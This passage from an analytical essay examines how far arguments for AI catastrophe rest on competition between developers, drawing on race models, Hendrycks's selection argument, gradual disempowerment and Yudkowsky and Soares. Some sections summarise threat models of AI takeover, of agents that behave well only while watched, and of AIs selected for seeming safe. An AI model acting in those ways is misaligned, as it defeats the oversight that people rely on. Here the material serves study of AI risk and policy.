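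*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes an argument Jackson and Pargetter made in defense of actualism. They accepted that the professor ought to say no, and also that she ought to say yes and then write. She cannot do both, but they argued that she can still do everything she ought to do, because if she did say yes and write, it would no longer be true that she would fail to write, and she would have lost the reason to say no. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they added that the options to compare depend on the question we want answered. So "Should developers promise to slow down?" and "Should developers promise to slow down and keep the promise?" can have different answers, both correct.

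Developers as a group could be in the professor's position. Promising to slow down and doing so might be best, making no promise second best, and breaking the promise worst, because the public would have relaxed without good reason. If developers would break the promise, an actualist would tell them not to make it. But they may be able to change what they would do. The professor could do this by asking a colleague to collect the review on Friday, and developers could do it through inspections and penalties.

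The analogy with the professor fails for a single developer worried about its rivals. The developer does not control what its rivals do, so actualists and possibilists would both tell it to take their conduct into account. It resembles the professor only when it predicts its own conduct, for example if it expects to abandon a pause as soon as investors complain.

### Forecasts that help to come true

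Sociologists use the term performativity for how economic theories can shape the economy they describe. The best-known example is the pricing of options, contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. A pricing formula, the Black–Scholes–Merton model, appeared in 1973, the year the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened. When an option cost more than the formula implied, traders could sell it, offset the risk by trading the underlying shares and hope to profit from the gap. Their selling pushed the price down towards the formula's value.

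Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo studied this history in *Constructing a market, performing theory*. They concluded that the model succeeded because traders used it and because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate, not because it had discovered price patterns that already existed. The CFA Institute's book review *Do Economists Make Markets* relays MacKenzie's report that prices came to match the model more closely.

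MacKenzie (2006) distinguishes generic performativity, in which people use a piece of economics in practice, from effective performativity, in which using it makes a difference. Executives who merely quote models of a race are an example of the generic kind. The critics claim that treating competition as fixed helps to keep it in place, which is a claim of effective performativity, so they need evidence that some executive, investor or legislator would have acted differently without the models.

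They should also avoid claiming too much. Kieran Healy warns in his review *MacKenzie's Engine* (2006) that performativity becomes trivial if it means only that people's joint action produces markets, which is true of every market. The opposite extreme is what MacKenzie calls the "crude claim" that sufficiently authoritative people could have made any formula come true. Brisset notes that the options model's success, which MacKenzie and Millo set out to explain, lasted from 1973 to 1987. Option prices moved away from the model after the stock-market crash of October 1987. A forecast of an AI race can likewise affect only people who might otherwise have held back.

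Geuss saw nothing wrong with holding a self-fulfilling belief as long as one knows it is self-fulfilling. In his example, people treat a group's members as lazy and unreliable, and the treatment makes them so. The error is to cite their behavior as an independent fact that justifies the treatment. In a stag hunt, the belief that "our rivals will race" can be self-fulfilling, so a strategist has a reason to be careful about repeating it.

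### What the realist can fairly say

People can model a constraint without endorsing it. A doctor who tells cyclists in a dangerous city to wear helmets is not defending the drivers, and telling cyclists to ride as if the roads were safe would get some of them killed. Plans that ignore competition can also do harm. A developer that slows down alone can lose to its competitors, and a safety organization that spends its whole budget on a treaty has nothing left if the talks fail.

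Political philosophy has a similar dispute. Its "realists" want theory to begin from conflict and disagreement rather than ethical ideals. Verovšek, in *Imperfect Theorizing in an Imperfect World*, argues that this biases them towards the status quo. Geuss, a leading realist, turned to the critique of ideology to correct the bias, though Verovšek thinks he failed. But according to Cozzaglio and Favara (2021), in *Feasibility Beyond Non-ideal Theory*, some realists think their theory need not be limited to what is feasible.

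The realist's reply is a better defense of an individual planner than of a whole field. The doctor can leave the roads to the city's engineers because the city has engineers to work on them. But if every AI strategist leaves the market to someone else, nobody works out what it would take to change it. Geuss also observed that a belief can stabilize a social order without justifying it. People who think their rulers are too strong and ruthless to resist may help keep them in power while hating them. Similarly, a strategist can deplore the race and still help sustain it by persuading others that resisting it is pointless.

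### Three tests

A fair test has to let a realist pass. Three questions can be put to anyone whose advice rests on competition:

1. Does the strategist ask what sustains the competition? If markets need support, the supports are places where someone could change them.
2. Does the strategist compare remedies that would change the competition with remedies that leave it alone? Calling a change infeasible means little without an estimate of what would happen if people tried.
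3. Would the advice differ if the competition were weaker? If competition is really the reason for the advice, a large enough change in the competition should change the advice.

Suppose two strategists, Martin and Ruth, advise the same developer. The developer has a two-month lead over its nearest rival, and a full safety test of its new model would take four months. Both strategists recommend releasing the model after a six-week test and write that "competition leaves us no choice this year."

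Martin writes in his memo that the market rewards speed and that nobody can change this. He does not ask why the company is short of time, and he proposes only a larger safety team and better testing software. When a colleague asks what he would advise if the company had a two-year lead, he replies that he would still release after six weeks, because the revenue would pay for research. He fails all three tests, and his answer shows that he wanted the revenue whether or not a rival was close behind.

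Ruth attributes the hurry to a funding deal that pays out only if revenue doubles by December, and to the lack of a law requiring rivals to run the full test. She estimates that renegotiating the deal would take until spring and that a testing law has a 15 percent chance of passing within two years. Neither would help with this release, so she recommends running the short test, limiting access to a few hundred customers at first, and funding a campaign for the law. She says she would wait for the full test if the company had a five-month lead or the law were in force.

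Ruth passes the tests, but she may be wrong. Her estimate of 15 percent could be far too low. A critic can at least challenge it, whereas Martin gives no estimate to dispute. A company could also publish Ruth's memo and spend nothing on the law, so the tests check reasoning but cannot establish sincerity.

Failing the tests does not prove that a text naturalizes competition either. An engineer writing about how to detect deception in a model does not have to discuss funding deals. Geuss noted that people can divert attention from a social conflict without believing anything false. Martin naturalizes competition because he writes that nobody can change what the market rewards, when a new funding deal or a testing law could. If he had left that sentence out, a critic could fairly have said that he neglected the alternatives, but would have needed more evidence to show that he thought there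 were none.

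## The part competition plays in arguments for AI risk

Most arguments that AI could be catastrophic mention competition, but some depend on it much more than others. One test is whether the conclusion would still follow if a single careful developer built advanced AI with no commercial or foreign rivals. The criticism that AI safety thought treats competition as a natural fact applies only to arguments that depend on rivalry, and writers who make those arguments need to explain why the rivalry will last.

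### Competition that consumes everything else

In *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander (2014) named destructive competition after the biblical god of child sacrifice. He described what he called multipolar traps, in which many competitors want the same thing and one discovers it can get more by giving up something else of value. Competitors who copy it survive and the rest fail. Eventually everyone left has made the sacrifice, and they are all worse off with nobody ahead.

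In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If every owner runs one, each earns $700. An owner who then switches his filter off earns $999, while the others drop to $699. Every owner has the same incentive to do this, and if they all do, they all earn nothing again.

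Alexander had to explain why such traps have not already destroyed everything people value. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, summarises Alexander's answer as four restraints: spare resources, physical limits, the need to satisfy human beings, and coordination. Alexander thought technology would erode the first three. Physical limits force employers to let workers sleep, for example, but machines don't need sleep. Coordination would remain, but a country that coordinates at home may still lose to foreigners who accept no limits. He concluded that humanity's best hope was a "Gardener", a single entity powerful enough to end the competition and devoted to human values. A superintelligent AI might be able to fill this role.

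This argument depends entirely on competition, because the traps consist of competition. Alexander defended the premise with a long list of examples, which show that such traps exist but don't establish that AI developers are in one they can't escape.

Alexander did not think all traps were permanent. In another example, families take second jobs to outbid one another for houses near good schools, and he observed that a government could free them by banning second jobs. The fish farmers would need only a fine. If the others ran their filters, a farmer fined $300 a month for not running his would earn $699, a dollar less than if he ran it. Alexander therefore passes the first of the three tests, since he asks what would end the competition. He does worse on the second, which is whether he compares remedies. Treaties, inspections and liability rules lie between a national law and an all-powerful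 Gardener, and he gave little reason to think that all of these must fail.

### Selection among AIs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that AIs will meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. He expects companies to customise AI agents for different jobs, developers to build new agents from old ones, and the most useful agents to spread.

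Hendrycks's other premise is that selection tends to favor selfishness, by which he means behavior that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Suppose a company changes its AI agent's instruction from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law." The agent now has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will want one like it. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, and that people could lose control of them because they will also be more capable than people.

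He cites the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If copies are exact, it reduces to:

change in the average = covariance of the trait with the copying rate ÷ average copying rate

If half of all agents are unscrupulous, and companies make 1.2 copies of each for every copy of a scrupulous one, the covariance between being unscrupulous and being copied is 0.05. Dividing that by the average copying rate of 1.1 gives a rise in the unscrupulous share of about 4.5 percentage points in one round. After ten rounds the share reaches 86 percent. If inspections and fines make unscrupulous agents less profitable, and companies make only 0.9 copies of each, the covariance is negative and the share falls to 26 percent after ten rounds. The equation holds in both cases. It can't be used on its own to predict which traits will spread,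 because that depends on what the environment rewards.

Hendrycks treats natural selection as certain once the three conditions hold, and only its intensity as uncertain. The intensity matters a great deal because people could easily correct a weak tendency towards selfishness. He expects strong selection pressure if AIs adapt fast, many varieties exist, or economic or international competition is intense.

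Hendrycks partly defends the claim that competition erodes safety. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, whereas nobody fully understands how modern systems reach their answers. He attributes this loss of control to the competition to build the most impressive models. However, the newer methods worked much better, so a developer with no rivals would probably have adopted them too, though perhaps more slowly.

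Hendrycks also tells an optimistic story without competition, in which a lab called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it cheaply enough to discourage others from developing their own. Its trustworthy researchers then shape nearly all advanced AI, and things go well. He thinks this scenario is highly improbable, but it confirms that his main conclusion depends on several developers competing.

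A weaker conclusion still holds because, unlike OpenMind's researchers, a real monopolist might not know how to make AI do what it intends. It would still keep some versions of its AI and discard others, and it might keep the ones that are best at seeming safe. Hendrycks compares this to Volkswagen's cars, which ran more cleanly during emissions tests than on the road.

### Who does the selecting in a market

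The analogy with biology is fairly close on the first two conditions and much looser on the third.

| Condition | In biology | Among AI products | What a law could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Mutation and the mixing of genes | Different designs, goals and safeguards | Forbid some designs |
| Inheritance | Offspring receive their parents' genes | Developers reuse code and data, and rivals imitate | Order developers to withdraw a dangerous model |
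| Selection | Some organisms leave more offspring | Some products attract more buyers, investment and imitators | Change which products are profitable |

Market competition differs from natural selection in that companies can change without going out of business. In Hendrycks's own example of web browsers, Google's Chrome beat Microsoft's Internet Explorer, but Microsoft survived and later built a browser on the same technology as Chrome. Companies can copy a rival's safety practices as well as its features if doing so is profitable. Unlike a moth, which cannot darken its wings because it expects soot, a company can also change in advance, such as by redesigning a product because it expects a new law.

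A company has a reason to reject an AI that would deceive it, and deception is one of the traits Hendrycks fears. It has much less reason to reject an AI that cheats only outsiders, so selection by customers cannot replace regulation.

The most important difference is that a legislature can see where selection is heading and redirect it by changing the rules. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, calls it an unfortunate truth that AIs will "simply be more fit than humans." But fitness depends on the environment. If the law barred AIs from owning property and required a person to approve every large payment, a very capable AI might spread only as far as people wanted, for as long as they could enforce the law.

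Hendrycks agrees that rules can counteract selection. He compares evolution to a market that needs oversight, wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, and urges companies and nations to cooperate "to extinguish competitive pressures." He also proposes safety research, including an artificial conscience that would block an agent's harmful actions, and alliances of AIs that could restrain a dangerous one. So he thinks people could change the competition. When he writes that companies and countries resisting automation "will simply be outcompeted", he is describing what happens if they resist separately.

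He doubts that the rules would hold. Capable agents might behave well only while someone is watching, and laws have little effect unless someone enforces them. Legislatures are also in a competition themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports MacInnes and colleagues' argument that when states compete, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." A country that restrains its AI might lose influence to one that doesn't.

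This is a serious objection, but selection among states is much weaker than selection among products. There are only about 200 states, conquest has been rare since 1945, and badly run governments often last for decades. Most of the pressure comes from governments copying rivals they fear. Copying is faster than conquest, but officials choose whether to do it.

### Replacement without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe in which no AI has to plan a takeover, or even to disobey. Their argument runs as follows:

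1. Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems need their work.
3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. AI also pursues whatever harmful aims the systems already reward, and does so more effectively.
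5. Failure in one system spreads to the others, for example when rich companies buy political influence.
6. People eventually lose the power to direct their societies, and perhaps even to feed themselves.

The second step is the most original. Businesses cater to people because people have money, which most of them earn by working. In the United States, wages have made up around 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. Governments likewise depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue as a warning, since a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them.

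Competition serves mainly to explain why replacement would be hard to resist. Companies that insist on close human oversight would lose to companies that let AI decide, and cautious states would lose to less cautious ones. Kulveit and colleagues mostly treat these pressures as given, citing work on business and international relations, and do not try to measure them.

They also list motives that would remain if the rivals disappeared. AI workers are cheap to copy and never tire, which would also appeal to a monopolist. A government with no foreign enemies might still want an obedient bureaucracy, or police who never refuse an order. People may choose an AI companion because it is always patient. The conclusion therefore still holds without competition, but in a weaker form. A single company or government could still replace people step by step, but if it noticed the danger, it could stop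 without a rival taking its place. In this argument, competition matters more as an obstacle to stopping than as a reason to start replacing people.

Kulveit and colleagues notice some of the arrangements behind the competition. They note that employers pay taxes and meet safety standards when they hire a person, but have few equivalent costs when they use AI. A legislature could change this by taxing or regulating AI work. They also call culture "reflective", unlike natural evolution, because people can steer it through education and criticism. People can likewise steer a market by passing laws.

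They propose several such laws, including compulsory human oversight of important decisions, limits on what AI may own, and taxes on AI revenue to support human work. But they expect these to serve "mostly as stopgaps". The more a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind. Rules can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI and pays everyone an income, people come to rely on the state for money as it stops needing them.

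Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades shaping policy and public attitudes, as a historical example of corporate influence. Many governments did eventually tax cigarettes heavily and ban smoking indoors, so the example also suggests that such influence can be overcome. But this took a long time, and Kulveit and colleagues fear that with AI, people could lose the power to correct a mistake before they recognise it. They therefore want faster democratic processes, AI delegates to represent people's interests, and international coordination. They admit that nobody has a plausible concrete plan, but they believe intervention is still possible.

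Kulveit and colleagues do fairly well on the three tests. They identify some of what sustains the pressure, they consider changing it, and much of their advice would be easier to follow if the pressure were weaker. They do not estimate how likely their remedies are to work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption, that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption leaves out the possibility that governments, or the disruption itself, would interrupt that progress.

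### When a single careful project would still fail

The central claim of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) does not depend on competition between developers. They argue that developers train modern AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and so cannot choose exactly what the systems will pursue. A superintelligent AI with aims even somewhat different from ours would have reason to take the resources we live on, and we could not stop it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes the conclusion as loss of control by default. If the reasoning is right, it applies to a lone developer, a public laboratory or a socialist government as much as to a company in a race.

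Yudkowsky and Soares do not rely on competition to show that superintelligence is dangerous, but without competition their forecast that somebody will build it soon is weaker. The book's description presents an accelerating race among companies that do not understand their own systems. A developer with no rivals could wait, and on their argument waiting would save everyone.

Their remedy includes delaying superintelligence "anywhere in the world until alignment has been guaranteed", in the words of Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas. Alignment is the problem of making an AI's aims match ours. This remedy presupposes that governments can stop the race. Yudkowsky has sounded more fatalistic, as in a 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, where he wrote that humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom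 Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Someone can predict that people won't try hard and still believe that a serious effort would succeed.

How much competition matters depends partly on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, even developers in a hurry will manage it. If nobody can do it with methods like today's, a careful monopolist will fail too, and market reforms will help only if they keep anyone from building the system. Competition matters most when alignment is possible but slow. If it takes four more years of work, a developer with a six-month lead would lose that lead before finishing, while one with no rivals could take the time. Much of the disagreement between the critics and writers like Yudkowsky rests on how hard alignment is, a technical question outside the scope of political economy.

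Other dangers arise without competition. A terrorist could misuse a model released by a monopolist. A small group that controls the most advanced AI could use it to seize power, and this danger may grow as rivals disappear. Hendrycks warns that a repressive regime could build its own values into an AI and use it to watch the public, making the regime's rule nearly impossible to undo. His OpenMind story ends well only because the researchers "resist becoming corrupted with power." Merging several developers into one would ease the pressure to cut corners, but it would also remove the competitors best placed to challenge a developer that abused its position.

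## What formal models of AI races assume

Several economists and philosophers have used mathematical models to argue that competition erodes safety, which makes the argument's assumptions explicit. A quantity in a model is exogenous if the modeller sets it, and endogenous if it follows from the choices of the firms in the model. A critic who suspects that race models treat competition as a natural fact can start by checking which quantities are exogenous.

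### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, that it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

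A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much it minds another team's victory. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − *e* with probability *s*. Overtaking therefore pays only if

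*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), up to a maximum of 1. Being safer than Δ/*e* would provoke a challenge, and the leader has no reason to be less safe because it is already winning.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5, an even chance of disaster. The runner-up would have to cut its safety below 0.2 to win, but it can expect a payoff of 0.2 (0.5 × 0.4) by standing aside, so it does not challenge. If the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the runner-up could win with safety just under 0.5, giving it a higher expected payoff than the 0.32 from standing aside. If enmity were halved to 0.3, the same lead would allow total safety with no change in the technology.

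Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out the average risk when chance sets each team's capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A high *µ* means that ability matters much more than risk-taking. With *µ* at 1 and enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
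| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually means more risk, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With *µ* at 6, the risk is about 2 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams in their model are safest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. But this result assumes that each team chooses its level of safety once and can't observe rivals and respond, so the model leaves out inspections that might build trust.

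In this model, skimping on precautions is the only cause of disaster, so a team with no rivals would choose total safety and achieve it. The model therefore assumes that a single careful developer would succeed, which is the point on which Yudkowsky and Soares and the critics of capitalism disagree. Although the model can show how competition adds to the danger, it can't show that competition is the main source of it.

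The paper suggests ways to change the quantities its model takes as fixed. It proposes reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims, and reducing the number of teams by encouraging them to merge. It is more fatalistic about *µ*, where "there is little we can do" because the technology largely determines it. Yet the next sentence proposes steering research towards approaches that give little reward for taking risks.

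### Developers who copy success

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how behavior spreads when people imitate whoever is doing well. In its model, developers race towards a large prize. Some take precautions at every step, while others skip them and move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. A third type takes precautions only as long as its rival does.

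The model measures winnings per unit of time, so a developer that finishes sooner earns more. Suppose the prize is 100, skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, and the race is short enough that the prize outweighs any income along the way. Two developers of the same type split the prize, and an unsafe developer always beats a safe one to it. Expected winnings then depend on the chance of disaster:

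| Chance of disaster for an unsafe developer | Safe, if all are safe | Unsafe, if all are unsafe | Safe, if half are safe | Unsafe, if half are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 25 | 90 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 25 | 56 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 25 | 11 |

When the risk of disaster is 50 percent, all developers would do better if they all took precautions. But in a mixed industry, unsafe developers earn more than twice as much as safe ones, so others copy them until none take precautions. A rule enforcing precautions would make them all better off. At 90 percent, no rule is needed because unsafe development dies out without one. At 20 percent, a rule would do harm by the model's measure, since developers gain more from speed than they lose in disasters.

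If an unsafe developer moves *r* times as fast as a safe one, the case for regulation holds when the chance of disaster is between 1 − 1/*r* and 1 − 1/(3*r*). When *r* is 1.5, that range is 33 to 78 percent. Han and his co-authors also found that under some conditions in long races, a government would improve welfare by encouraging risk.

These results are useful against the assumption that a safety rule always helps, but they measure only the developers' welfare. A 20 percent chance of losing its winnings may be a good bet for a company, but it is a terrible one for the public if the same accident kills bystanders. Applying the lower threshold to advanced AI therefore requires adding the harm to outsiders, which could bring the threshold close to zero.

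### When firms race for something they expect to regret

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the risk of what they call doom, but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, each spends a larger fraction on speed, so AGI comes sooner and doom is more likely.

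In the model, the expected value to a firm of reaching AGI also turns from positive to negative once the number of firms passes a critical level, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

In an example with invented numbers, success is worth 100 to the winner, and every firm loses 200 in a disaster. If two firms race and the chance of disaster is 20 percent, the winner can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200, or 40. If six race and the chance is 40 percent, the winner can expect −20. But a firm whose rival wins can expect −80, so each would still rather be the winner. With equal chances of winning, each firm can expect −70 overall, so all six would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that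 drops out alone is better off only if its exit cuts the chance of disaster from 40 percent to below 35, and one firm out of six may not make that much difference.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as possible, even though they expect to lose by it, because the winner takes a large prize and later arrivals get little. The paper also finds that well-designed legal liability can deter firms from deploying unsafe systems. Racing in this region is therefore rational only under certain legal rules, which a legislature could change.

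Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors considered four kinds of policy, each of which helps in some circumstances.

Consolidation reduces the number of firms and the pressure to favor speed. This result counts against the AI Now Institute's plan to break up big companies, but it assumes that the industry's total resources stay the same. A break-up that attracted new investors would change both the number of firms and the amount they could spend. The comparison also covers only speed and catastrophe, so it doesn't show that a merged company would treat its customers or a democracy well.

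Limits on resources, such as computing power, always delay AGI. Extra resources raise the chance of doom once AGI arrives if there are more firms than the critical number, but they can lower it if there are fewer, because developers then have room to spend on safety as well as speed. Dziuda suggested limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

A firm can also gain by committing to a slower, safer course if its rivals believe the commitment and slow down in response. A cautious government project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to take more care. Both findings depend on rivals easing off when a competitor becomes less of a threat. A rival might instead speed up if it saw a chance to pull further ahead.

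The model is also relevant to Karpf's complaint that Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. Bueno de Mesquita pointed out that firms may support industry-wide rules because common limits relieve them of the pressure to sacrifice safety.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms deploy AI and finds that competition can distort the timing in two opposite ways. The advantages of moving first can lead firms to deploy too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also delay so that they can learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risk themselves.

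### Fixed quantities and policy

A model can hold a quantity fixed even if people could change it. A model of a farm may fix both the rainfall and the wheat subsidy, though a legislature can change only the subsidy. When Armstrong and his co-authors compare two teams with five, they are also examining the effect of a merger policy. The mathematics is the same whether the number of teams is a natural fact or is set by a competition authority.

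More recent models treat some of the older assumptions as things that policy might change. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated what would happen without the contest for market leadership. The model covers the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on the share of computing power used for research, they take 69 months, with a 4.1 percent chance.

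These outcomes differ because labs compete for a commercial prize and because each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates. The share of the gap in risk that competition explains depends on which factor Gan removes first. Removing competition first closes over 90 percent of the gap, while the average over both orders is 65 percent. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead, the figures fall to 69 and 44 percent.

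These percentages are less solid than they look. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then set the strength of the contest to produce that behavior. The other forces in the model supply less than a tenth of the incentive needed, so the contest had to supply the rest. If labs actually raced more slowly, a weaker contest would be enough to explain their behavior. The model therefore shows only that if labs do race this fast under these risks, the fight for commercial leadership must be a large part of the reason.

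Gan's comparison of remedies is more useful to a legislator. Requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, lowers the risk only from 75 to 53.6 percent, because the labs can still race. If a single lab adopts the cautious research share, its rivals slow down only part of the way toward it. Complete openness works as well as a common limit. If every lab published its capabilities findings at once, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger that its research added. Gan admits that real companies publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals would also read the results.

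Information also has a different effect in models where firms can react to one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that each decide when to stop for good. When the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. They varied how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped, and how confident it is that the rival is rational rather than a fanatic who will never stop.

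With little trust, both firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. At moderate trust, faster detection can lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, which destroys the equilibrium in which both stop early until detection becomes fast enough to restore it. Unlike the 2013 model, a model like this can help in judging an inspection scheme. Their later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, adds that restraint is harder to sustain when firms hide their newest systems for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

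Every one of these models still leaves something out.

| Model | Fixed from outside | Policy it cannot evaluate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Number of teams, enmity, importance of capability | Mergers that might draw in new teams |
| Han and colleagues | Prize, length of the race, speed gained by skipping precautions | Funding rules that might lengthen the race |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Value of being first, total resources when the number of firms changes | A break-up that might attract new investment |
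| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Two firms, speed of safety progress | Public funding of safety research |
| Gan | Number of labs, commercial prize, growth of computing power | Chip controls that might slow that growth |

A modeller can try different values for anything in the middle column. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for example, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain. But the model does not include anyone who pays for that progress, so estimating how much of it a billion dollars of public money would buy takes evidence from outside the model.

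The models usually leave out policy as well. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2013 paper, a reader asked Armstrong about adding a government regulator as a parameter. Setting a minimum for *s* would do this quite easily. It would be much harder to make the regulator endogenous, so that companies could lobby it and a disaster or an election could change its policy. Without that step, a model can show what a good rule would achieve but not whether anyone will pass it.

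The models therefore don't have to treat competition as a natural fact, though people who use them can. Someone who reads that three firms will race for a fixed prize, and concludes that only better safety techniques can help, has mistaken an assumption for a finding. Models of this kind will also tend to make mergers look better than they are, because the number of firms is easy to vary in an equation, while the danger that a single firm would abuse its power is hard to express in one.

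### How bad it is to come second

The payoffs are also set outside the model, and the case for racing depends on them. In *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022), Katja Grace objected that people who call AI an arms race often do not check whether the payoffs fit. If building AI is likely to kill whoever builds it, winning may not be worth much, and the situation may not be a prisoner's dilemma.

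Her objection is easy to test with the concept of enmity. Suppose two firms each decide whether to build a powerful AI, and each AI has an independent 40 percent chance of causing a disaster. If one firm builds, the chance of avoiding disaster is 60 percent. If both build, the chance is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 percent, and each firm has an even chance of winning. As before, a firm values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0.

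At an enmity of 1, a firm places no value on a rival's success. If the rival builds, the firm gets 0 by holding back and can expect 0.36 × 0.5, or 0.18, by building, so it builds. At an enmity of 0.5, the firm values a rival's success at 0.5. If the rival builds, holding back now gives 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30, while building gives 0.36 × 0.75, or 0.27, so the firm does better to hold back. If it also values a world without the technology at more than 0.6, which is what it could expect from building alone, then holding back is best whatever the other firm does, and mutual restraint is the only equilibrium.

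The firm's choice to hold back depends on the danger a second AI adds. If it added none, the firm's expected payoff from building would be 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45, and the firm would join the race. Readers can enter their own probabilities of doom with the sliders in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher.

Enmity depends partly on law. A company that cares only about profit, and expects none if it comes second, has an enmity of 1, because it expects to earn nothing whether a rival wins or the world ends. Its employees and most of its shareholders would much rather lose to a competitor than die. Rules about whose interests directors must serve, or about what the winner owes everyone else, could bring the company's payoffs closer to theirs. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applied the 2013 model to one such arrangement, a promise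 by firms to share exceptionally large profits.

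## How competition affects safety in experiments and in company conduct

Race models assume that competitors cut back on safety whenever doing so benefits them. Experiments can test whether people behave this way, and the record of AI companies can show how much choice they have under competition.

### Volunteers in a race

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which tested a game like the one in Han's 2020 model on real people. They recruited 471 volunteers through the research website Prolific, and 340 finished. Each volunteer played a company racing against one other player's. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. A round paid each player 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If only one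 chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 points and the other got 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of this was proportional to the share of their moves that were Unsafe, and reached 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, if every move was Unsafe.

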